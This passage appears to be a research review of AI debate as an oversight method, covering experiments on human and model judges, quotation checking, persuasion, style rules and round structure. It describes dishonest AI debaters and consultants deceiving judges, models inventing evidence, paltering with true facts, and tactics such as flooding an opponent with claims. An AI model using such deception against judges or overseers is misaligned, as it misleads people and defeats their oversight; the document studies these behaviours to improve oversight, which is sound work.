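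Consultancies, by contrast, mostly failed because the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which accounted for 52% of the judges' mistakes in consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges said consultancies felt considerably harder because they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding something.

### Debates between language models

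The 2023 experiment also used GPT-4 as debater and consultant, with human judges, and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations, and its debates gave judges only about a third as much new text per round as debates between people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

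Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate when they used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and put more effort into making it persuasive. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy without access to the story picked the one most likely to convince the judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Consultants could write up to 300 words per argument, the same as two debaters combined.

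The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after training, selecting them for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They read a finished transcript in static debate, and could comment or ask questions after each round in interactive debate. Consultancy had the same two formats, with GPT-4-Turbo asking the questions in the static one.

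| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static format (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). Letting people question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers. They had also run smaller trials with other questions, prompts and word limits. Human accuracy in static debate ranged from 86% to 92% across these trials and the main test, and people were more accurate with debate in every comparison with consultancy. This consistency makes the 2024 result stronger than the 2023 one.

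The judges' confidence could also be used to filter verdicts. Discarding the static-debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence would have left 65% of the questions, judged with 94% accuracy. These judges were somewhat underconfident in debates, as the 2023 judges had been when their confidence was below 90%.

Judges made mistakes in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater chose its quotations badly, often missing a passage that clearly proved its case. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Missing evidence was also the main cause of mistakes in consultancy. In 74% of the mistaken sessions, judges couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

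People who judged debates were right 88% of the time, but they would probably have done better by accepting GPT-4-Turbo's own answer. The model answered 92.5% of such questions correctly when given the story.

### What happened when debaters became more persuasive

If training rewards debaters for winning, they will become more persuasive, and judges might then be easier to fool. Khan and colleagues tested this with language models as judges. They built 20 debaters from four models, varying how many versions of each argument some could choose from and giving others a critic that suggested improvements. The debaters met in a tournament in which each pair argued both sides of every question.

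From the results, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted chance that the judge picks the first one's answer is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of the time. A debater's overall rating depends only on how often it persuades the judge, so developers can calculate it even for questions whose answers nobody knows. Because the correct answers were known in this test, the researchers could also rate each debater separately on defending right answers and on defending wrong ones.

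Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models. But in consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate, because choosing the most convincing version of an argument improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones.

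This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that rewarding persuasion can help judges reach the right answer. One likely reason is that the story contains better evidence for the right answer, so skill at finding evidence helps the honest side more. The ratings may partly have measured that skill, since the stronger debaters within each family of models used more verified quotations.

There is less evidence from people. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human verdicts on debates and consultancies by two lower-rated models, and people judged these debates less accurately than debates by GPT-4-Turbo. But the two models produced very similar results even though their ratings differed by 139 points. The researchers concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo also changes the underlying model, not just its persuasiveness, so a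 better understanding of the story could explain the difference in accuracy. Picking the best of 16 arguments also optimizes for persuasiveness much less strongly than training a debater to win.

### Later results with people

Human experiments since 2024 have confirmed that debate can beat consultancy, but judges were less accurate on questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. Both debaters were GPT-4o and could cite reference sources. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views, so they came with strong opinions, unlike people judging debates about obscure science fiction.

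Judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. This ten-point gap matches both earlier experiments, but debate improved on the judges' first answers by only about seven points. Debate's advantage was large for judges with mainstream views (71.1% against 55.9%) but not statistically significant for sceptics (69.0% against 64.3%). Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancies turned a correct first answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

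Judges were also better calibrated in debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335. Both scores are poor, since always answering 50% would score 0.25. Judges in both formats were overconfident, most of all when they were more than 80% sure.

Final accuracy was lower still in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where debaters had no source to quote and relied on a strong model's general knowledge. Human accuracy after debate was 57.6%, about 16 points above the judges' first answers. The gain was larger than in the COVID-19 experiment, but the judges started with much lower accuracy. The judges and questions also differed, so the missing source may not fully explain the lower final accuracy. Even so, this result gives designers little reason to expect accuracy near 88% without checkable quotations.

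### Adversarial argument or pieces of the text?

Debaters in the hidden-passage task argue with each other and reveal parts of the story to the judge. If judges are more accurate mainly because they see those parts, the experiments are weaker evidence about debate than about the value of reading relevant passages.

In the 2023 experiment, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story and consultants quoted 5.8%. The amount of quoted text therefore does not explain the gains. The difference is that a consultant quotes for one side, whereas in a debate each side quotes what the other would rather leave out. This fits the finding that missing evidence was the main cause of mistakes in consultancy.

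Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The order was the same in consultancy. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side on balance, probably because misleading a judge is easier in free prose than with verified quotations.

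They also varied the number of rounds. In the first round, both debaters write without seeing each other's argument, so a one-round debate is double consultancy with verified quotations. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, so replies added little for them beyond the benefit of hearing both sides.

Neither experiment ran these comparisons with people, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. But a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts in 2023 came after one round, which suggests that replies might have corrected some of them. That figure covers only mistakes, so it doesn't show that judges who stopped early were wrong more often. The opponent may also help without replying much, because Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent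 fails to refute it. They also suggest that consultants quoted more because their claims lacked this support.

The most plausible reading is that much of the gain comes from letting two opposed parties choose what the judge reads, and that their replies to each other have not been shown to help human judges. A direct test would give one group of judges only the quotations from both sides, a second group the opening statements with quotations, a third the full debate, and a fourth passages of the same total length that a search tool picked. If the fourth group did as well as the others, a designer could drop the debate and improve the search tool.

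### When partial checking misleads

The blog post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports an experiment, with only language models as participants, in which a little checking made judges perform worse. This is unexpected if quotations help because judges can check them, since more checking should then help more.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not read the description, but it could submit a limited number of the debaters' claims to a checker, another copy of the 70B model, which could read it. The checker answered "yes" if the description supported the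 claim, "no" if it contradicted the claim, and "not addressed" if it did neither.

The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one or two checks as with none. To find out why, the author read the debates that a judge had judged correctly without checks but incorrectly with them.

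In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the checker had rejected a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. One judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention any dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". The judge then distrusted the honest side. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge had checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's whole argument.

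The experiment shows only a limited amount about debates in general. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, so the dishonest debaters were evidently not very convincing, and checking could hardly have improved the judge's accuracy. Each condition with up to five checks had 318 debates drawn from only 106 questions, and for the smaller judge the differences at one and five checks are small enough to be chance. The 20-check condition had just 39 debates, too few to show that extensive checking is better than none. The author also suspects that the wrongly rejected claims result from a flaw in this particular checker.

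Exact matching avoids that flaw, because software can reliably check whether a string of words occurs in a text. But an honest debater who gets one word of a quotation wrong receives an "unverified" mark, and the judge may hold it against a true claim. The problem of true but irrelevant claims still applies in full. A verified mark makes a passage look authoritative whether or not it bears on the question, and people could plausibly make the same mistake as the smaller judge.

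### Choosing the quotation rules

Both debaters need the same source, fixed before the debate begins, so that each can find what the other omits. The software that checks quotations should match punctuation as well as words, and should show the surrounding sentences or let the judge open them. None of these experiments tested showing the context automatically, but it would directly counter the trick of quoting half a sentence. Quotation works well for questions that a few passages can settle, but poorly for others, such as those whose answer depends on the tone of a whole story or on a pattern across many examples. Michael and colleagues propose other kinds of checkable evidence for other subjects, such as running a disputed computer program or linking to web sources.

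Judges reached 84% accuracy in 2023 with a limit of 250 quoted characters per debater per turn, which is a reasonable starting point for texts of similar length. Experiments need some limit because a judge who sees the whole story no longer depends on the debaters. In practical use, showing the judge the whole text would be fine if the judge had time to read it. Both sides should have the same limit. It is also worth blocking repeated passages, since 35% of AI debaters' quotations in 2023 were of text they had already used. Model judges did well with quotations alone, so a designer could also test letting debaters quote freely but argue only briefly.

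Software should check that each quotation matches the source's wording, since this doesn't require the judge or another model. The opponent should check that the quotation isn't taken out of context, and so needs at least one chance to reply after seeing it. If a model also checks factual claims, the designer should first measure how often it rejects true ones, and should split compound claims into parts so that one doubtful detail doesn't get the whole claim rejected. Debaters should be able to challenge the model's answers.

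Judges also need to know what the marks mean. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones until the instructions explained the difference in detail. For human judges, a label such as "these words appear in the source" would be more accurate than "verified", which could suggest that the argument is sound. Judges also should not have to vote against a debater over a single failed check. Michael and colleagues left out such a rule because honest debaters make mistakes too. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

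## Restricting debaters to calm, factual statements

Quotation rules cover only the evidence. Debaters argue the rest in their own words, which gives a liar more freedom. Irving and Askell suggested that people might judge best when debaters keep to "calm, factual statements", but that phrase combines three rules. A tone rule requires neutral wording. A claims-only rule allows only statements that can be true or false, which excludes insults and pleas but permits lies. A truth rule allows only true statements.

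Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a factory leak killed the fish in a river. The fish actually died upstream of the leak, when a heatwave lowered the oxygen in the water. The debater who wrongly blames the leak writes: "For years this heartless factory has poisoned our river. Now thousands of innocent fish have suffocated, and any decent person can see who killed them." The table shows how this debater might make the same argument under each rule.

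| Rule | Rewritten argument | Who must know the truth to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "The factory has polluted the river for years. Thousands of fish have now died, and the factory is clearly responsible." | Nobody |
| Claims only | "The factory leaked solvent on 3 June, and about 2,000 fish died on 5 June. A laboratory found solvent in their gills, so the leak killed them." | Nobody |
| Truth | "The factory leaked solvent on 3 June. About 2,000 fish died on 5 June." | Whoever checks each statement |

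The tone rule changes almost nothing except the adjectives. The claims-only rule makes the debater more specific, but the laboratory result is made up. The truth rule removes the made-up result, but the argument is still misleading because it leaves out where the fish died.

### Enforcing each rule

A tone rule needs a definition of neutral. The scoring guide in *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (2025) has a usable one. It describes the lowest level of emotional appeal as mainly factual content in "neutral, detached language". A designer could put this definition in the debaters' instructions, have another model rewrite any statement that doesn't fit it, or ask judges to penalize such statements. Judges would apply penalties inconsistently, because people disagree about what is emotional. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues,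 2025), people rated the emotional appeal of short arguments, and the correlation between raters was only 0.2.

Another option is to leave the wording unrestricted and tell everyone that style doesn't count. The debate instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) warn debaters that the judge "will ignore speaking style, rhetoric, and presentation". People may be unable to ignore style. In the detective-puzzle experiment by Liu and colleagues, only 30% of participants could tell afterwards which side had used a rhetorical device. Those who could had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a device may help people discount it, or sceptical readers may be both better at noticing devices and harder to persuade.

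Software can enforce a claims-only rule without knowing which claims are true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in a sample of messages, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The designer still has to decide how strict the filter should be. "The leak killed the fish" is a factual claim, but nobody can look it up the way they could look up the date of the leak. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with a strict filter that kept specific, verifiable claims and excluded vague generalities, value judgments and inferences. That is reasonable for counting facts, but in a debate it would remove the inferences that debaters need to make an argument.

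A truth rule is the hardest to enforce, because someone has to find out whether each statement is true. Instructing the debater to be truthful leaves this to the debater, which has a reason to cheat if training rewards winning. A fact-checking model can do better where sources exist. Hackenburg and colleagues used one that could search the web, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals. But it was checking claims about British politics, and people want debate for questions on which the available sources may be incomplete or hard to understand. If debaters cite sources, the checker only has to confirm that each source supports the statement, but the source may be wrong.

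The rule can also cover just part of what debaters say. Irving and Askell published an informal debate about quantum computing in which each debater could truthfully cite one sentence from Wikipedia and was free to lie about everything else. Any truth rule must at least exempt the answer itself. Otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could not state it, and whoever enforced the rule would have to know the right answer before the debate began.

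### What emotional wording does to judgment

No published experiment appears to have compared judges' accuracy in calm, factual debates and in emotional ones. The nearest evidence on tone comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied single arguments. They took 200 short arguments, each containing one of five common fallacies, such as a faulty generalization or a personal attack. Language models wrote four emotional versions of each, using loaded words, vivid imagery or a personal story. Three people read each of the 1,000 arguments and named the fallacy, if they saw one.

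People called 91% of the original arguments fallacious, but only 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the type of fallacy in the emotional versions. Their F1 score, which reflects both missed fallacies and wrong labels, fell from 0.56 to about 0.48 out of 1. Loaded words and personal stories lowered the score more than imagery did.

The score also varied with the emotion readers reported. It was 0.44 for no emotion, 0.28 for fear and 0.34 for sadness. It was 0.53 for enjoyment, but the difference from no emotion was not statistically significant. These comparisons are weaker than the main one because the researchers could not assign people to feel an emotion. About three-quarters of the time, the intended emotion was not the one that human raters saw in the text.

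This is some support for a tone rule, but it doesn't show that calm debates would be easier to judge. All the arguments were fallacious, so the experiment didn't show whether emotional wording also makes people more willing to accept sound arguments. If it does, emotion on both sides of a debate might cancel out. There was also no opponent to point out the fallacy. The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which, in more than half of cases, adding or removing emotion didn't change how convincing an argument was.

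A tone rule also leaves a liar many other devices. A debater can use jargon and length, two of the devices that Liu and colleagues tested, in a calm tone, and might rely on them more if emotional language is banned. The devices shifted verdicts in that study even though both debaters had instructions to keep to the facts of the detective story. Attention to evidence may matter more than tone. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But the evidence may have been clearer in some puzzles than in others.

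### Dense factual claims persuade, and more of them are false

Restricting debaters to factual claims would not make them less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked to a language model that tried to change their opinion on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. One was to present many facts and pieces of evidence, others were to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, and a basic one was simply to be as persuasive as possible.

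The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the same pattern among human persuaders.

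The extra claims were less reliable. When instructed to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share of claims that the fact-checking model rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information. It made slightly more false claims than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model producing as many facts as possible apparently starts to run out of true ones.

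In a debate, a judge may therefore respond to the number of facts instead of their quality. This would lower the judge's accuracy if it helped the debater arguing for the wrong answer more than it helped the opponent. The effects may cancel out if both debaters can produce equally long lists, but a debater willing to invent facts can always add more. These experiments cannot show whether accuracy falls, because they concern political opinions, which have no agreed right answers.

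### An instruction to be accurate

Most of the claims that Costello and colleagues studied were false, so their work comes closer to testing judge accuracy. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. The researchers measured belief in the theory on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

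When standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it was about equally persuasive arguing for and against the theory. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. In the next experiment, the researchers instead told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
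|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Must be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

The accuracy instruction weakened the case for conspiracy theories by more than half and left the case against them about as strong. This is the best available evidence that a truth rule can help the right side more than the wrong one. However, participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, and those in the second were about ten years younger on average. The randomized comparisons within each experiment support the same conclusion, because the model was clearly better at arguing against the theories than for them only when it had the accuracy instruction.

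Part of the improvement would not carry over to debate, because a debater trained to win would not abandon its side as GPT-4o sometimes did. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to support a theory, GPT-4o didn't, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Restricting a committed liar to the truth therefore probably reduces its effect by closer to a third than two-thirds.

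The remaining effect came largely from paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. A model can emphasize suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply a false one, as the debater did with the leak and the dead fish. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 5.1 points with the accuracy instruction and by 11.5 without it. Checking statements one at a time cannot catch this, so the opponent has to supply the missing context, as with misleading quotations.

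Models also differ in how they respond to such assignments. In the fourth experiment, which again allowed invented evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually agreed to support conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, so a model like it would be a poor choice for the dishonest debater in an experiment. Claude raised belief in the theories at least as much as Gemini did, although 41% of Claude's claims for them were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

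### Can an opponent refute a false fact?

The main objection to limiting debaters to factual claims is that it encourages liars to replace emotional appeals with invented facts, which may work better. People are poor at spotting these during a conversation. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 26.5% of the claims supporting conspiracy theories were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them. Participants still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale).

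In those conversations, nobody was there to object. The case for the rule is that a factual claim gives an opponent something to refute. "Any decent person can see who killed them" contains almost nothing that anyone could disprove. If a debater instead says a laboratory found solvent in the gills, the opponent can ask which laboratory, and the judge can ask to see the report.

Costello and colleagues found encouraging evidence that refutation can undo false persuasion without undoing accurate persuasion. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, a second model rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard accurate arguments against a theory also had a corrective conversation, which left the effect of those arguments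 intact.

A debater would find this harder. Before the correction, participants had read that the AI might have used false information, and the correcting model knew the first model's instructions. The first model could not reply. In a debate, the judge hears two parties accuse each other of lying and has no such warning about either. Judges must also check the refutation rather than trust it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that when language models judged code and logic problems, criticism helped only if the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the pairings where debate did not help, judges checked far less after a critic joined.

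Refuting false claims also takes space. In the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues recorded, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An honest debater limited to 150 words per turn, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, could not properly answer them all. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show mathematically how a debater can exploit this. One true fact can make an answer look wrong until the judge hears a second fact that explains it away. Each time the dishonest debater raises such a fact, the honest one has to spend a turn explaining it, or several turns if the explanation has several parts. The dishonest debater can keep doing this until the judge runs out of patience.

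A claims-only rule therefore needs a limit on the number of claims, low enough for the opponent to answer each one. The limit matters even more if the rules treat unanswered arguments as conceded, as those in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* do, because a debater could then win claims by making more than the opponent has room to answer.

### Why small facts are not enough

A designer might want to make every claim easy to check by allowing only small, specific facts. Kovařík and Carey analysed an extreme version of this rule, which they call feature debate. In their model, the world consists of a long list of elementary features, and debaters can argue only by revealing the value of one feature at a time. They cannot gain by lying, because the judge can verify a disputed feature. After each side has revealed *N* features, the judge updates correctly on all 2*N* but does not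 consider why the debaters chose them.

If the right answer depends on at most *N* features, the honest debater can reveal them all and win, but if it depends on *N* + 1, the judge's error can be as large as possible. The problem is worst when one answer takes more facts to establish than the other. Suppose the debate is about whether all 50 valves in a plant work. They do, but the judge starts out thinking each valve is as likely to be broken as not. After ten rounds, the honest debater has shown that ten valves work, and the opponent has made only true but irrelevant statements about the paint. The judge calculates that the chance that the other 40 all work is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so the opponent wins.

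Letting the honest debater make one general claim, such as "All 50 valves work, and my opponent cannot name one that doesn't", would solve the problem. The opponent must then either name a valve, which the judge can test, or concede the point. The claim is too large for the judge to check directly, but it implies 50 smaller claims, and showing that any one of them is false would disprove it.

Kovařík and Carey describe the same process in a version of the cat-or-dog photograph game. If one debater says that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says it is a white cat's collar, each claim limits what that debater can say next. Eventually one of them contradicts their own answer or an earlier statement, or says something specific enough for the judge to test. Since a true account is consistent with itself, this should favour the honest side. Kovařík and Carey believe that such commitments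 are critical to debate's success, but their mathematical model does not include them, so this is an argument rather than a proved result.

A claims-only rule should therefore allow general claims and inferences, as long as the debater says what would show them wrong. "The leak killed the fish" would pass if the debater added that fish upstream of the leak should have survived. The opponent could then point out that the dead fish were upstream. Software could list each debater's commitments beside the transcript so that the judge doesn't have to remember them.

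### Testing the rules on people

The evidence on each rule is indirect, so a designer should test tone and claims separately. In one experiment, the same debaters can argue the same questions under four conditions: no restriction, a tone rule, a claims-only rule, and both rules. Debaters should write new arguments for each condition. Having a model rewrite old arguments in a calmer style would not show how the rules change what debaters choose to argue, and it might alter the reasoning. When Chen and colleagues tested emotional rewriting, they found that models preserved the original reasoning in 89% of cases.

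The 712 judgments needed to detect a ten-point difference between two formats would also be enough to detect an effect of that size from either rule, since half of the judgments come from debates with the rule and half from debates without it. Detecting whether the rules work differently in combination would take many more. Until someone runs such a test, a limited number of refutable claims is a better default than a ban on emotional language, because it gives the opponent specific claims to answer, while a tone rule at best removes a distraction. An instruction to be accurate is easy to add, but a designer should not count on a trained debater to follow it.

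### Questions about values

Now suppose the town asks whether it should close the factory. The debaters might agree that the factory employs 200 people and that its leaks harm the river, but still disagree about what to do, because the answer depends on how much jobs matter compared with the river. A strict claims-only rule would exclude any statement about which matters more, so the debaters would have to influence the judge's priorities through their choice of facts alone. One would describe the workers' families and the other the fish, and neither could openly challenge the other's priorities.

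The rule also wouldn't make such debates less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that lists of facts changed people's opinions on political issues more than moral appeals did. The case for a tone rule is also weaker for these debates. Chen and colleagues point out that an emotion can be justified, as fear is when the house is on fire. If residents are distressed about losing the river, that is relevant to the decision, and neutral wording could hide how strongly they feel.

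One solution is to turn the value judgment into a factual claim about the person asking. In Irving and Askell's holiday example, Blue says that the user prefers being too hot to being too cold, which the user can confirm. For a town with many residents, a debater could make a conditional claim, such as "If the town puts jobs first, it should keep the factory open." The opponent can dispute this by showing that closing the factory would create more jobs than it destroyed. The judge then decides what follows from each set of priorities, and the town chooses which priorities to adopt.

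Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to remain however much people know and however long they think. They propose that an AI system recognize these cases and either choose an action that is reasonable on both views or leave the matter to further human deliberation. A debate format can allow for this by letting the judge answer that the question depends on values, so that neither debater wins just by sharing the judge's priorities.

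Judge accuracy is hard to measure on such questions, but it can be partly tested. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. Otherwise identical applications got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants an employer should call back, but most people agree that the name should not matter. A designer could hold debates about the same résumés under each style rule, swap the names, and count how often the verdict changes.

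## Choosing rounds, length and cross-examination

Designers also have to decide how many turns debaters get, who speaks first, how long each turn can be and who may ask questions. In theory, debate depends on replies, because an honest debater needs a chance to expose a lie. In experiments so far, however, judges have gained little from anything after the first criticism of an answer.

### One round or several

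*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested people on arguments with no replies. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to argue about stories from QuALITY, the dataset used in the later hidden-passage experiments. Each argument defended the right answer or a tempting wrong one in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting passages from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

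The judges were 194 online workers who could open the story for only 90 seconds, far too little time to read its roughly 5,000 words. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' chosen passages, and the story with passages and arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the passages but no arguments. In a survey of 91 judges, those who said they had read the passages scored significantly higher than those who had not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference.

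One possible reason was that neither argument responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding replies. Freelance writers attacked the existing arguments one at a time, again citing passages. Sixteen judges, the better half of a group of 32, gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the replies. They had up to five minutes for each verdict and could abstain. At first, the payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. In the comparison condition, judges saw the passages from both stages but none of the arguments.

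The table gives the share of verdicts that were correct, leaving out abstentions.

| What judges saw | Abstain below 60%: before replies | Abstain below 60%: after replies | Abstain below 75%: before replies | Abstain below 75%: after replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 81% | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Passages and arguments | 78% | 78% | 82% | 83% |

Neither the arguments nor the replies made a significant difference. Two people rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing is not an obvious explanation.

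These null results are compatible with the later experiments in which debate beat consultancy. Parrish and colleagues gave judges passages from both sides in every comparison, so they measured what arguments add to those passages. They found no benefit, which fits the view that most of debate's advantage in the later experiments came from showing judges passages quoted by both sides. Their test of replies is less informative because it had few judges, each writer replied only once, and judges who could look at the story had less need of an opponent to tell them what was in it.

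Model judges have shown a similar pattern. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate with a debater trained for single-turn debates and one trained for two turns. Replies may matter more when questions are hard. On the study's hard questions, judges scored 65.7% with debate and 62.0% with double consultancy, in which nobody replies. On the easy ones, they scored 82.5% and 82.2%.

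### One answer and one critique

Those experiments were about texts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports tests on programming tasks and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, solves the problem. Another, the critic, is free to agree or disagree with the solution and gives its reasons. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics. All the judges were language models.

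The scores below are macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly. In each pairing, the larger or newer model debates and the other judges.

| Task | Debater / judge | Debate with rebuttals | Solution and first critique | Proposer argues alone | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
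| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
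| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat open consultancy in five of the eight pairings. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when shown only the solution, so debate only avoided the harm done by a proposer arguing alone. Long one-sided argument did even more harm in the larger Qwen pairing on mathematics, cutting the judge's score from 0.641 to 0.535.

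Most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. On the code and puzzle pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. But the critic has already read the solution when writing that message, so the result supports using one informed response. It leaves open whether two independent opening statements would work as well.

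In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. It was not enough for a model to check solutions better than it produced them, since that was true in every code and puzzle pairing, including the two where debate failed. In those two, the critic was no better a classifier than a judge who saw only the solution. The paper draws this condition from only five pairings, so it is still a hypothesis, well supported for models but untested for people.

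Judges often followed the critic even when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err more often on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely accepting the critic's view without checking it. Rebuttals should have helped in these cases by letting the proposer correct the critic.

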